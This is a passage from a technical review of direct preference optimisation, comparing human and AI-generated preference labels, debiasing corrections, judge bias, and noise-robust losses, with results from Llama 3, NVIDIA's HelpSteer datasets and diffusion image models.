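where $v$ measures how complex the set of possible policies is, $\nu$ is the rate at which the judge and people disagree, and $e_w$ is the error in the weights. More AI labels shrink only the first term. The second depends on the human sample, but a better judge makes that sample go further. If disagreement falls from 40% to 10%, a quarter as many human labels give the same bound.

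$\nu$ also includes people's inconsistency, so if human labels were as noisy as those in HH, $\nu$ would stay high no matter how good the judge became.

The second method, Debiased Identity Preference Optimization (DIPO), builds on IPO and doesn't assume the Bradley-Terry model. It tries to maximise $P(\pi)$, the probability that people prefer the policy's answer to the reference model's, with the usual penalty for drift. During training the policy writes new answers and the AI judge compares them with the reference model's, which gives an estimate $\hat P_{\text{AI}}(\pi)$. DIPO then corrects it:

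$$\hat P(\pi) = \hat P_{\text{AI}}(\pi) - \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\hat Z_i - Z_i\big)\big(w_i^{(1)} - w_i^{(2)}\big)$$

For each human-labelled pair, $Z_i$ is 1 if people preferred the first answer and 0 otherwise, and $\hat Z_i$ is defined the same way for the judge's choice. The weight $w_i^{(1)}$ is high if the policy is likely to write the first answer and the reference model the second, and $w_i^{(2)}$ is high in the reverse case. If the judge overrates the kind of answer that the policy tends to write, the correction lowers the estimate.

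Xia and colleagues tested both methods with deliberately biased judges. For Reddit summaries, they adjusted a small Qwen model to favour longer summaries. For HH dialogue, they adjusted it to favour replies to which it assigned a high probability. Claude Haiku 5.5 took the place of human labellers in these tests and supplied 20% of the training labels. The table gives win rates, in percent, against the datasets' own summaries and replies, as judged by Haiku and GPT-6 Luna.

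| Method | Summaries (Haiku) | Summaries (GPT) | Dialogue (Haiku) | Dialogue (GPT) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DPO, mixed labels | 71.8 | 71.9 | 57.0 | 53.8 |
| DB-DPO | 74.6 | 74.1 | 59.7 | 55.4 |
| DPO, only Haiku's labels | 81.6 | 77.2 | 64.5 | 58.9 |
| IPO, mixed labels | 65.6 | 67.7 | 58.8 | 54.7 |
| DIPO | 69.8 | 67.0 | 60.6 | 57.1 |
| DIPO+ | 75.8 | 72.2 | 62.7 | 57.6 |
| IPO, only Haiku's labels | 78.3 | 77.2 | 63.6 | 59.1 |

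DB-DPO closed 28% to 41% of the gap between training on mixed labels and training on Haiku's labels alone. The gains are modest, at 1.6 to 2.8 points. Each comes from one training run, and every win rate has a margin of error of 1 to 2 points. For summaries, though, DB-DPO beat ordinary DPO at all four shares of Haiku labels tried, from 5% to 30%. DB-DPO with 10% Haiku labels did slightly better than ordinary DPO with 30% when Haiku was the judge, and about equally well when GPT-6 Luna was.

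DIPO helped less reliably, and on summaries it did slightly worse than IPO according to GPT-6 Luna. DIPO+ adds a term based only on the Haiku labels. That term also halves the effective penalty for drift, so some of DIPO+'s improvement may come from the weaker penalty.

The results show that the correction can recover one model's preferences from another's biased labels. They are only indirect evidence that the correction would work with human labels, because Haiku is probably far more consistent than a crowd of people.

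*Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) offers some evidence from real votes on images. It applies a similar correction to 5,000 random pairs from Pick-a-Pic, a collection of people's choices between generated images. It compares four versions of each image generator, and the table gives the share of prompts on which each version's image got the highest score from ImageReward, which scores images automatically.

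| Labels | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | PixArt-Σ |
|---|---:|---:|
| 25% human | 19.1% | 19.0% |
| 25% human, 75% AI | 23.1% | 22.2% |
| 25% human, 75% AI, with correction | 28.7% | 28.7% |
| 100% human | 29.1% | 30.1% |

The corrected mixture did nearly as well as human labels on every pair. However, the correction made almost no difference on PickScore, another automatic score, and no people judged the final images.

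### Why AI labels can win

AI labels are more consistent than human ones. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is "high-noise and low-bias" and AI data is the reverse. To make simulated annotators vary as much as people do, *AlpacaFarm* (2023) had to flip a quarter of their choices at random. In the Zephyr experiment, DPO also fitted GPT-4 Turbo's labels faster than the human voters', as we would expect if GPT-4 Turbo chose more consistently. A quarter of the way through training, the loss was 0.21 on GPT-4 Turbo's labels and 0.28 on the human ones.

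A regular pattern is easier to learn from a few thousand pairs, but DPO will also learn a consistent bias in the labels, as with ROUGE. Random human errors, by contrast, tend to cancel out.

But human errors are not always random. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that annotators often make up an opinion on the spot, especially about values. In two datasets, they found that people's inconsistency leaned in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Some of that change may come from removing people with different but sincere views. Still, if part of the inconsistency is systematic, collecting more labels of the same kind won't remove it, and human data is more biased than Lambert's rule suggests.

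AI labels may also appear better than human labels because the judge and the labeller have similar biases. If GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4 both favour numbered lists, a model that learns from GPT-4 Turbo's labels to write more lists will score higher when GPT-4 grades its answers, whether or not people find the lists useful.

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured a related bias, in which a judge favours models trained on its own answers. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts, and smaller "student" models learned to imitate those answers. The three large models then compared the students' answers. The leakage score is the percentage by which each judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates for that student. If each judge gives its own student a 60% win rate and the other judge gives that student 40%,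 the average is 50% and the score is 20%.

For GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6% with Mistral 7B as the student and 27.9% with Qwen 2.5 14B. For Llama and Gemini, it was 16.4% and 21.9%. For GPT-4o and Llama, it was close to zero, so every large score involves Gemini. A score near zero doesn't prove that two judges are fair, since they may have similar preferences and favour the same student.

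These students copied whole answers, including the teacher's wording and format. In a same-answers test, the labeller only chooses between answers, so any bias has to pass through those choices. Results from Xia and colleagues suggest that the bias can still be substantial, though we might expect it to be weaker than when students copy whole answers. In their tests on summaries, using only Haiku's labels beat mixed labels by 9.8 points when Haiku was the judge and by 5.2 points when GPT-6 Luna was. For dialogue, the leads were 7.5 and 5.2 points. Some of the improvement therefore remained when another company's model judged, but a good part of it was specific to Haiku.

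The RLTHF experiment also fits this explanation. Claude was the judge, and models trained on GPT-4o's labels did no better than models trained on the original human labels. But the experiment used different answers and a different starting model from the Zephyr test, so the change of judge may not explain the result.

How much shared taste matters depends on how far the judge's taste differs from people's. On 500 comparisons of data-analysis agents in *DSArena*, three recent language models each agreed with the human vote 66–67% of the time. They gave more weight than people did to statistical justification and less to clear visual presentation. Their choices also ranked the agents in a noticeably different order from the human votes. These differences vary by judge. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was less favourable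 than people to answers that comply with sensitive requests, while the other models it tested were closer to people.

Human judges can also share a labeller's taste. A model trained on Arena votes should do best when Arena visitors judge it, and that would be a fair result if the aim is to please them. The three annotators in the Zephyr test worked for one company and may have wanted different things from a chatbot than the thousands of anonymous visitors whose votes trained the model. Asking new Arena visitors to choose between the two models would have tested more directly whether DPO had learned what those voters preferred.

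## Larger models and larger human-labelled datasets

The largest models in the 2023 experiments had about 6 billion parameters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta used DPO and human comparisons to train Llama 3 405B, which has 405 billion parameters.

### Six rounds of comparisons for Llama 3

Meta trained Llama 3 in six rounds and collected new comparisons in each. At each turn of a conversation, annotators compared responses from two of several versions of the model. The versions differed in training data and strengths, which made the responses more varied.

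Annotators also marked the chosen response as significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better. Meta trained only on pairs marked significantly better or better. For some prompts, the annotator then improved the chosen response, either by editing it or by telling the model what to fix. This gave a ranking of three responses, with the edited one first. As the model improved, Meta made the prompts harder.

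General English made up 82% of the comparisons. Coding, other languages, and reasoning with tools each made up 5% to 7%. Meta did not publish the total number of comparisons, so it is unclear how the dataset compares in size with HH.

Meta used the comparisons twice in each round. It first trained a reward model on all the comparisons collected so far and used it to pick the best of 10 to 30 responses to each prompt, which became examples for SFT. It then ran DPO, mainly on the newest comparisons, whose responses came from the best models of the previous round. Those responses were probably much closer to what the model itself would write than the ones in the Reddit and HH experiments.

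Models generated most of the text used in Llama 3's post-training. The SFT data included only small amounts of human-curated material, and the coding portion alone had over 2.7 million synthetic examples. People mainly wrote prompts and judged responses. According to Meta's overview, both SFT and DPO used human-annotated and synthetic examples, but it gives no split for DPO. The DPO pairs seem to have been mostly human-labelled, though perhaps not all were.

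### Changes to the DPO loss

Meta set $\beta$ to 0.1 and made two changes to keep training stable. The first was to leave formatting tokens, such as the marker that ends a response, out of the loss. Both responses in a pair contain this marker, so DPO raises its probability in one and lowers it in the other. Meta found that this could make the model repeat itself at the end of a response or stop abruptly.

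The second change adds a term that rewards the model for giving the chosen response a high probability:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Llama 3}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - 0.2\, \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

This helps to stop the chosen response from becoming less likely, which ordinary DPO permits. In the earlier worked example, log ratios of +2 and −1 gave the same DPO loss as −1 and −4. The log probability of the chosen response is 3 lower in the second case, which adds $0.2 \times 3 = 0.6$ to the loss. (If Meta divided this term by the length of the response, the difference would be much smaller.)

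This term trains the model to imitate the chosen responses, so the combined loss no longer has the optimum given by the DPO derivation. Meta also averaged the weights of models from several runs with different data or settings. Llama 3 is therefore good evidence that a modified DPO can run at this scale, but weaker evidence about the original loss.

Meta also tried PPO and reports that DPO needed less computation for large models and performed better, especially on instruction-following tests such as IFEval. This contradicts the comparisons on HH and on the five datasets that Ivison and colleagues used, where PPO tended to perform better. New preference data in every round may have helped DPO, or Meta may not have been able to tune PPO thoroughly on such large models. The paper gives no scores for its comparison, so it is hard to choose between these explanations.

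### What Llama 3's human evaluations compared

Meta tested the finished model on about 7,000 prompts that it kept hidden from the teams training the model. Of these prompts, 60% were hard. Annotators compared Llama 3's responses with a competitor's on a seven-point scale, and Meta counted a win only when one response was rated "better" or "much better". Llama 3 405B did about as well as the January 2024 version of GPT-4 and had mixed results against GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

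These comparisons don't show how much DPO contributed. Llama 3 differed from GPT-4 in architecture, initial training and SFT data, any of which could have made it better or worse. Meta notes that tone, structure and length strongly influenced the annotators' verdicts. DPO can easily change all three, so it may well have had a noticeable effect, though this is only a guess.

A better test would have people compare the model just before and just after DPO on the same prompts. Even this test would understate the value of the human labels, because the reward model trained on them had already been used to select the SFT examples.

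### Two rounds of labelling at NVIDIA

NVIDIA published both its labels and a direct comparison of training methods. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) started from the prompts and responses in HelpSteer2, where annotators had rated each response separately. The same annotators had also compared the two responses to each prompt, on the −3 to 3 scale that NVIDIA later used for HelpSteer3-Preference. The scale had no zero for ties because the researchers wanted annotators to look for small differences. Annotators also wrote a reason for each choice.

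The researchers also filtered the verdicts in the same way, keeping the three closest and dropping the pair if those three spanned more than two points. For example, if the verdicts were −3, −1, 2 and 3, the three closest would be −1, 2 and 3, which span four points, so the pair would be dropped. The researchers then removed pairs whose average rounded to zero. Together, these steps removed about 30% of the pairs and left 7,118.

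In the raw verdicts, people agreed only moderately (weighted kappa 0.489) when they had to judge both the direction and the strength of a preference. Agreement rose to 0.878 after all the filtering, mostly because of which verdicts the researchers kept.

The comparisons also contained information that the ratings lacked. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

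Careful labelling seems to have improved reward models. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier test on difficult chat comparisons, in which Llama 3 70B reward models trained on HH, Open Assistant or the first HelpSteer scored no more than 60%, while one trained on HelpSteer2 scored above 80%. These datasets differ in their responses as well as their labels, so careful labelling may not explain the whole difference.

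### DPO and reinforcement learning on NVIDIA's labels

Wang and colleagues then tested three versions of DPO. Besides the ordinary loss, they tried two that use the strength of the preference, $m$, which is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". With $z$ for the DPO margin, these are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = -\log \sigma(z - m), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{scaled}} = -m \log \sigma(z)$$

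The first requires a larger gap when the preference is stronger, much like the offset Amini and colleagues used for Reddit summaries. The second has the same effect as showing the model a "much better" pair three times.

The alternatives to DPO were PPO and REINFORCE, an older and simpler reinforcement learning algorithm. Both used a reward model trained on NVIDIA's human labels. For REINFORCE, the model generated four responses to each prompt, and the reward of each was compared with the average of the other three, so no critic network was needed. If the rewards are 2, 1, 1 and 0, the first response is 1.33 above the average of the others, so training makes it more likely. The last is 1.33 below, so training makes it less likely. The two middle responses match the average of the others, so training does not push them in either direction.

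All the runs started from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. GPT-4 Turbo judged the results on MT-Bench, on a version of AlpacaEval that corrects for length, and on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena.

| Method | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval | Arena Hard | Characters per response |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting model | 8.22 | 38.1 | 55.7 | 1,729 |
| DPO | 8.66 | 40.4 | 52.8 | 1,502 |
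| DPO with margin | 8.58 | 41.1 | 52.6 | 1,497 |
| Scaled DPO | 8.74 | 41.0 | 52.9 | 1,515 |
| PPO | 8.74 | 43.8 | 58.6 | 1,843 |
| REINFORCE | 8.98 | 57.6 | 85.0 | 2,200 |

DPO raised the first two scores. The third, Arena Hard, fell by about three points, which is within the margin of error, so DPO may have made no difference there. The three versions of DPO scored too close together to rank with confidence.

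PPO did slightly better than DPO, though scaled DPO matched it on MT-Bench and the gap on AlpacaEval could be due to chance. REINFORCE did much better than all the other methods, beating PPO by 26 points on Arena Hard with the same reward model. The choice of reinforcement learning algorithm therefore mattered far more here than the choice between PPO and DPO. Wang and colleagues suspect that PPO's learned critic made its estimates biased and unstable, which fits Rafailov and colleagues' explanation for PPO's poor results on film reviews.

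Response length explains at most part of REINFORCE's lead over DPO. LLM judges often favour long answers, and REINFORCE made responses 27% longer than the starting model's, while DPO made them 13% shorter. But REINFORCE still led DPO by more than 16 points on AlpacaEval after the correction for length.

PPO and REINFORCE benefited from human ratings that DPO did not use, because their reward model was trained to predict the helpfulness ratings before it was trained on the comparisons. They could also keep generating new responses for the reward model to score, whereas DPO trained on 6,766 fixed pairs. The result suggests that training with a good reward model can get more out of a small human-labelled dataset, but it is unclear how much of the lead comes from the extra ratings.

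Meta had also already done its own preference training on the starting model. This may have left less room for DPO to improve it than if it had only been through SFT, although REINFORCE still produced large gains.

### More human labels, without DPO

For HelpSteer3-Preference (2025), NVIDIA collected 40,476 comparisons, more than four times as many as in the previous set. General questions account for 18,638 of them, code for 8,857, science and mathematics for 4,918, and languages other than English for 8,063. The dataset is still only a quarter the size of HH.

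Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct using REINFORCE with the leave-one-out average, which they chose because of the earlier results. They did not test DPO this time. The Arena Hard score rose from 62.4 to 87.0 with a reward model trained on the English comparisons, and to 80.7 with the reward model from HelpSteer2-Preference. The larger dataset therefore seems to have helped, although NVIDIA also trained the two reward models differently.

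A third reward model, trained only on the comparisons in other languages, raised the score to just 69.8, but it was the best of the three at RM-Bench, a test of whether reward models can recognise correct answers. Length also affected its accuracy less. Given a short correct answer and a short wrong one, it and the English reward model both picked the correct one about 85% of the time. When the wrong answer was long, the English model's accuracy fell to 60%, while the third model's fell only to 78%. GPT-4 and similar judges may also favour long answers, in which case some of the 87.0 may be due to length.

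The code comparisons had a different problem. A reward model trained on them alone picked the correct program only 54.8% of the time in one test, where guessing would give 50%. NVIDIA had asked annotators to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, but the test measured only correctness. DPO on the same pairs would also learn from this mix of criteria, because the labels don't show which criterion decided each choice.

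### Adapting DPO to image generators

The largest public collection of human choices that researchers have used for DPO concerns images. Text-to-image systems such as Stable Diffusion are *diffusion models*, which start from random noise and remove a little of it at each of many steps until an image appears. In training, the developer mixes an image $x_0$ with noise $\epsilon$,

$$x_t = \alpha_t x_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon$$

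and the network learns to predict the noise. A larger $t$ means more noise and less image.

DPO needs the probability of each response. For text, this is the product of the token probabilities, but a diffusion model can reach the same image along countless paths, and summing all their probabilities is infeasible. Wallace and colleagues avoided this problem with Diffusion-DPO, which makes two substitutions.

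The first replaces whole paths with single steps. The log ratio of a path is the sum of the log ratios of its steps. The function $-\log \sigma$ curves upwards, so by Jensen's inequality the loss at an average is never more than the average of the losses. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) explains that this gives an upper bound on the loss for a whole path. Training can lower that bound by drawing one step at random for each update.

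The second substitution uses the error in the predicted noise in place of a log probability, since a step is more probable under a model that predicts its noise more accurately. Let $e_\theta(x)$ be the squared error of the model being trained on image $x$, and $e_{\text{ref}}(x)$ the error of the reference model. The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\Big(B\,\big[\big(e_{\text{ref}}(x^w) - e_\theta(x^w)\big) - \big(e_{\text{ref}}(x^l) - e_\theta(x^l)\big)\big]\Big)$$

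where $x^w$ is the chosen image, $x^l$ is the rejected one, and $B$ combines $\beta$ with the number of steps and their weighting. The reduction in error does the job of the log ratio. The model should become better than the reference model at removing noise from the chosen image, by a wider margin than on the rejected one.

The errors change only slightly, so $B$ has to be large. With $B = 2{,}500$, lowering the error on the chosen image by 0.0002 and raising the error on the rejected image by the same amount gives a margin of 1, which corresponds to a 73% preference for the chosen image.

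As with text, the loss depends only on the gap between the chosen and rejected images, so the model can lower it by getting worse at both, as long as it gets worse faster at the rejected one. *Diffusion-SDPO* (2025) shows sample images from successive stages of training in which this seems to happen. The error on chosen images keeps growing, and the generated images become oversaturated or distorted. Meta's extra term for Llama 3 was meant to prevent much the same problem.

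### What hundreds of thousands of image choices added

The choices come from a web app where users typed a prompt, saw two generated images and picked one or declared a tie. *Pick-a-Pic* (2023) describes the first release, which had over 500,000 examples and 35,000 different prompts. The second version has 58,960 prompts and 851,293 pairs excluding ties, five times as many pairs as HH. It averages about 14 pairs per prompt, so it is less varied than its size suggests.

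In *SAIL*, He, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran a rough test of whether so many labels are necessary. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 and a larger model, SDXL, with Diffusion-DPO on 50,000 random pairs, and compared them with models trained on the full set. Three automatic scorers that predict human preferences rated images for 500 prompts.

| Model and training pairs | PickScore | ImageReward | HPSv2 |
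|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SD 1.5, no preference training | 20.62 | −0.013 | 26.21 |
| SD 1.5, 50,000 pairs | 20.80 | 0.072 | 26.38 |
| SD 1.5, about 850,000 pairs | 21.07 | 0.206 | 26.57 |
| SDXL, no preference training | 22.13 | 0.689 | 26.80 |
| SDXL, 50,000 pairs | 22.40 | 0.871 | 27.08 |
| SDXL, about 850,000 pairs | 22.59 | 0.934 | 27.27 |

With 6% of the labels, the smaller model achieved 39% to 47% of the full gain, and SDXL achieved 59% to 74%. More human labels kept helping, but with steeply diminishing returns. The runs may have differed in length, so it is uncertain how much of the gain came from the labels alone.

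These scorers are imperfect substitutes for people. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) tested four scorers on image pairs from 500 Pick-a-Pic prompts and found that their rankings matched users' choices 52% to 74% of the time. PickScore was also trained on Pick-a-Pic, so a high PickScore partly reflects that the model and the scorer were trained on the same users' preferences.

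He and colleagues then continued training without new human labels. The model, already trained on 50,000 human-labelled pairs, generated eight images for each new prompt, ranked them by its own implicit reward, and trained on the best and worst along with some of the original human pairs. After two or three rounds, it scored higher than the model trained on all the human labels on ImageReward and HPSv2, but not on PickScore. Because the model produced the new labels itself, this approach can only extend what it learned from the original 50,000 human choices.

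Labels from an outside model can have their own biases. The *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* experiments described earlier used Qwen2.5-VL, a model that reads both text and images, to label Pick-a-Pic pairs. The paper reports that Qwen2.5-VL favoured images with a consistent, coherent style and gave too little weight to prompt terms for realism, such as "8k" and "hyper-detailed". People cared more about realism, even when an image missed some of the requested style.

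### One fixed label for a whole image

Pick-a-Pic's images come from SDXL-beta and a modified version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, and nobody labels new images as the model changes during training. *A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning* (2025) therefore argues that DPO is limited by the dataset's coverage, while reinforcement learning can explore beyond that data. It accepts that DPO may be competitive where a large, good dataset exists.

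Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) also object in *ToPO* that Diffusion-DPO spreads the preference label evenly over the whole image and all the denoising steps, so much of each update has little to do with the user's reason for choosing. For example, a user might pick one of two robot images because the number 42 on the robot's chest is legible, although the images also differ in pose, background and lighting.

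ToPO gives more weight to some image areas and denoising steps. It adds the same noise to both images in a pair and measures where the reference model's errors differ. If the errors at one point are 0.1 and 0.4, the difference is 0.3, whichever image won. It then uses the reference model's attention, which links words to areas of the image, to favour differences related to the prompt. In a blind study with SDXL, people preferred ToPO's images to Diffusion-DPO's in 63.3% to 70.7% of comparisons.

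The comparison is useful evidence because people did the judging, and it shows that Diffusion-DPO leaves room for improvement on the same human choices. But ToPO adds a second term to the loss as well as the weights. Training also lasted only 500 updates, so a longer run of Diffusion-DPO might have narrowed the gap. The weights are a guess about why users chose as they did, since Pick-a-Pic recorded only which image they preferred.

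For video, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2025) did not use human choices in *RealDPO*. They point out that if every video a model generates has badly moving limbs, annotators will struggle to pick a winner. Their method always treats a real clip as the chosen response and the model's own videos as the rejected ones. People checked the real clips for quality but did not compare them with the generated videos, so the pairs are not human-labelled in this report's sense.

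In a user study that ranked five systems, RealDPO scored 73.3 for overall quality, compared with 65.6 for the original model and 58.2 for supervised fine-tuning. Cheng and colleagues call these scores win rates, but they can't be ordinary win rates, which would average 50% across the five systems, and these don't. Even so, their order shows that learning from the contrast between good and bad examples again worked better than imitating the good ones.

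### Where developers use DPO now

NVIDIA's switch to REINFORCE shows that a company can stop using DPO and still pay for human comparisons, which then train a reward model. In mathematics, logic and competitive programming, developers have started to use rules that check the answer as the reward, so they don't need preference labels. Wang and colleagues note that human feedback still matters for tasks such as storytelling, where no rule can check the result. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring specialists to annotate data.

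DPO has lasted better in image generation. The textbook *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) presents Diffusion-DPO as the extension of DPO to diffusion models, and researchers have adapted it to video, 3D objects and the repair of damaged images. Many new methods, including ToPO and SAIL, start from its loss. These examples cover only a few developers and research groups, so they can't show how common DPO is across the industry.

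Meta also uses DPO in a product. *Shape Your Feed* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets people say what they want in their social media feed, for example "more cooking" or "less clickbait". The system keeps a written profile of each person's wishes, and a small language model, Llama 3 8B, scores posts by how well they fit that profile. The system removes posts with low scores and moves others up or down.

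The scoring model trained in two stages with labels from different sources:

- For SFT, a group of language models, including Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-VL, decided by majority vote whether each post fitted a profile. Meta left out users' explicit feedback at this stage.
- For DPO, Meta built pairs from explicit feedback, such as clicks on "Show less". Few people give such feedback, so the language models supplied the preference wherever a user had not.

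Meta does not report how many DPO pairs came from each source, so the proportions of human-labelled and AI-labelled pairs are unknown. Even the pairs based on user feedback contain some machine judgment, because Llama 4 Maverick wrote an explanation for each label. A user who clicked "Show less" may have had a different reason, or may not have been able to name one.

DPO raised the share of suitable posts that the scoring model recognised from 74.9% to 79.4%, and the model's F1 score from 77.0 to 79.5. But the language models had labelled the test set too. On a separate set of 1,029 posts labelled by people, the final model had an accuracy of 95.8% and an F1 score of 75.1. The published figures imply that only about 8% of those posts were suitable, so a model that rejected everything would have an accuracy of about 92%. Meta doesn't report the earlier model's scores on human-labelled posts,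 so we can't tell from this test whether DPO brought the model closer to people's judgments.

Meta also tested the new system on real users in the United States and Canada for several months. People with the new system dismissed posts 1.7% less often and disliked them 2.7% less often than people with the old one. New feedback buttons alone produced no significant improvement in either figure, so changing the feed must have mattered. But the full system also included the profiles, new ways of finding posts, and the SFT model. To measure DPO's contribution, Meta would have to show some users a feed ranked by the model before DPO and others one ranked by the model after it.

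## How noise, disagreement and off-policy responses affect DPO

Some faults in human preference data hurt every method trained on it, because a reward model learns from the same labels as DPO. These faults need better data or a different loss. Other problems are specific to DPO, which has no reward model to reduce the effect of doubtful labels or to score responses that nobody has judged. Switching to PPO might help with these problems.

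### How wrong labels change the margin

When OpenAI's researchers compared the same pairs of summaries, they agreed with one another 73% of the time. Under the same assumptions as in the calculation for HH, this means about 16% of their judgments were wrong, compared with about 25% of the labels in HH.

Suppose careful readers would prefer summary A to summary B 90% of the time, which corresponds to a Bradley-Terry margin of $\log 9 = 2.20$. If labellers then record the wrong answer 16% of the time, A wins

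$$0.84 \times 0.9 + 0.16 \times 0.1 = 77.2\%$$

of the recorded comparisons, and the margin that best fits them is only 1.22. The direction of the preference survives as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. Strong preferences lose the most. A 60% preference keeps about two-thirds of its margin and a 90% preference keeps 55%, while a unanimous preference, which ought to have an infinite margin, ends up at 1.66. A reward model fitted to these labels shrinks its scores in the same way.

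Noise also makes the estimate less certain. In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) studied a version of DPO that corrects for a known error rate $\varepsilon$ in the labels. They proved, for a simplified class of policies, that it needs roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs as DPO with clean labels. That is 2.2 times as many when 16% of labels are wrong, 4 times at 25% and 25 times at 40%.

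Fu and Xue tested the effect on real comparisons by reversing some of the labels in 12,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness pairs. GPT-4.1-nano compared the trained model's replies with those of the SFT model. The table's third column is a simple prediction. Reversing 10% of the labels cancels out another 10%, which leaves 80% of the original signal, so the gain over 50% should shrink to 80% of its original size.

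| Labels reversed | Win rate after round 1 | Predicted | Win rate after round 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 58.2 | 58.2 | 63.9 |
| 10% | 56.8 | 56.6 | 59.7 |
| 30% | 53.0 | 53.3 | 53.2 |
| 50% | 50.6 | 50.0 | 49.0 |
| 70% | 49.2 | 46.7 | 42.8 |

The prediction fits closely until half the labels are reversed. Only the first round tests human labels. In later rounds, a reward model labelled the new replies, and Fu and Xue then reversed some of those labels too. The damage was larger by the third round, probably because each round started from a model that had already learned from the previous round's errors.

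Other experiments differ widely on how sensitive DPO is to noise. *ROPO* (2024) reports that preference data often contain 20% to 40% noise, whether people or language models label them, and cites a result in which ten more points of noise cut DPO's win rate by 30%. Fu and Xue's model lost 1.4 points in round 1 from the first ten points of noise. In the small Arena experiment by Devanathan and colleagues, reversing half the labels made almost no difference. That doesn't show that DPO tolerates noise, because if training barely improves a model, bad labels can't reduce the gain by much.

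### Two corrections that push in opposite directions

Eric Mitchell, one of the inventors of DPO, proposed *conservative DPO* (cDPO) in a 2023 note. It treats each label as right with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, and averages the loss for the two cases. Chowdhury and colleagues proposed *robust DPO* (rDPO), which subtracts the second case instead of adding it and then rescales the result. With $z$ for the DPO margin, both losses simplify to ordinary DPO plus one term:

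$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}} = -\log\sigma(z) + \varepsilon z, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}} = -\log\sigma(z) - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\, z$$

The extra term in cDPO penalises large margins. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the loss for a pair is lowest at a margin of 2.20, where the model assigns the recorded label a probability of 90%, and training reduces any margin above that. Because the extra term in rDPO rewards large margins, training increases the margin on every pair, including mislabelled ones, more strongly than ordinary DPO does.

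rDPO pushes harder on wrong labels, but it is correct on average. If labellers would choose A 90% of the time but make errors 16% of the time, they record A in 77.2% of comparisons, and DPO fits that figure. With $\varepsilon = 0.16$, rDPO recovers the original 90%, while cDPO settles at 68.5% because it applies the noise a second time to labels that already contain it. cDPO protects against overconfidence in single labels, but it makes the fitted preferences even weaker than DPO does.

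Chowdhury and colleagues first compared the losses on IMDb reviews, after reversing 40% of a sentiment classifier's labels. The average rewards were as follows, compared with 0.99 for training on clean labels.

| Training | Ordinary loss | Conservative version | Robust version |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DPO | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| PPO | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

PPO lost more from the noise than DPO did, so having a reward model did not protect it from wrong labels. For PPO, Chowdhury and colleagues applied the two corrections to the reward model's loss, and both helped. But the errors in this test were random and occurred at a constant rate, which is exactly the kind of noise rDPO is designed for.

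HH is a harder test because nobody knows its error rate. The researchers tried four values of $\varepsilon$ and found that 0.1 worked best for rDPO. They then measured how much each method improved on the SFT model's win rate against the chosen replies. For Llama 2 7B, with GPT-4 as judge, the improvement was 46% with DPO, 39% with cDPO and 51% with rDPO. For GPT-2-large, with a Llama chat model as judge, it was 22%, 18% and 24%. The methods rank in the same order both times, which matches the theory. But the gains from rDPO are modest and reported without margins of error, and the researchers picked $\varepsilon$ using part of the test set.

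rDPO also did better in Fu and Xue's experiments. With 10% of the labels reversed, it won 65.9% of comparisons with the SFT model, while the best round of ordinary iterative DPO won 61.5%.

The main difficulty with rDPO is choosing $\varepsilon$. A 77.2% share of the votes could come from a 90% preference and 16% errors, or from a 77.2% preference and no errors. One label per comparison isn't enough to tell these cases apart. In the second case, rDPO treats real minority preferences as errors and exaggerates the majority's preference. This might be why $\varepsilon = 0.1$ worked better on HH than the 25% error rate estimated from agreement figures.

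rDPO also keeps updating on a pair after its margin becomes large. The pair's weight stays above $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which is 0.125 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, whereas in ordinary DPO it falls almost to zero. A network that memorises a mislabelled pair can keep lowering the loss by pushing its margin further in the wrong direction. The correction works only if the network has to treat similar pairs alike, so that the effects of right and wrong labels can cancel out.

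A single error rate for the whole dataset is crude, since people make more mistakes on close calls. *RE-PO* instead estimates how likely each label is to be correct, using expectation-maximisation, a standard method for inferring unobserved quantities. *DPO-PRO* penalises the model for being confident where the evidence for a preference is weak, which is closer to the idea behind cDPO.

### One judgment per pair

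Even if every label is honest, a single label can't show how much people disagree. If 80% of people prefer one reply to another and the dataset records one person's choice, the recorded preference is either 100% or 0%. As with the perfectly consistent IMDb labels, no finite margin fits such a pair exactly, and the ideal policy never writes the rejected response. Most responses in a dataset such as HH appear in only one pair, so those that were rejected have lost every comparison.

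Real training usually stops well short of this. At a margin of 5, a pair's weight in the update is below 1%, so the margin grows slowly from there. Similar pairs with opposite labels also limit each other's margins, unless the network can memorise them separately. The danger is greatest with small datasets and many passes over the data.

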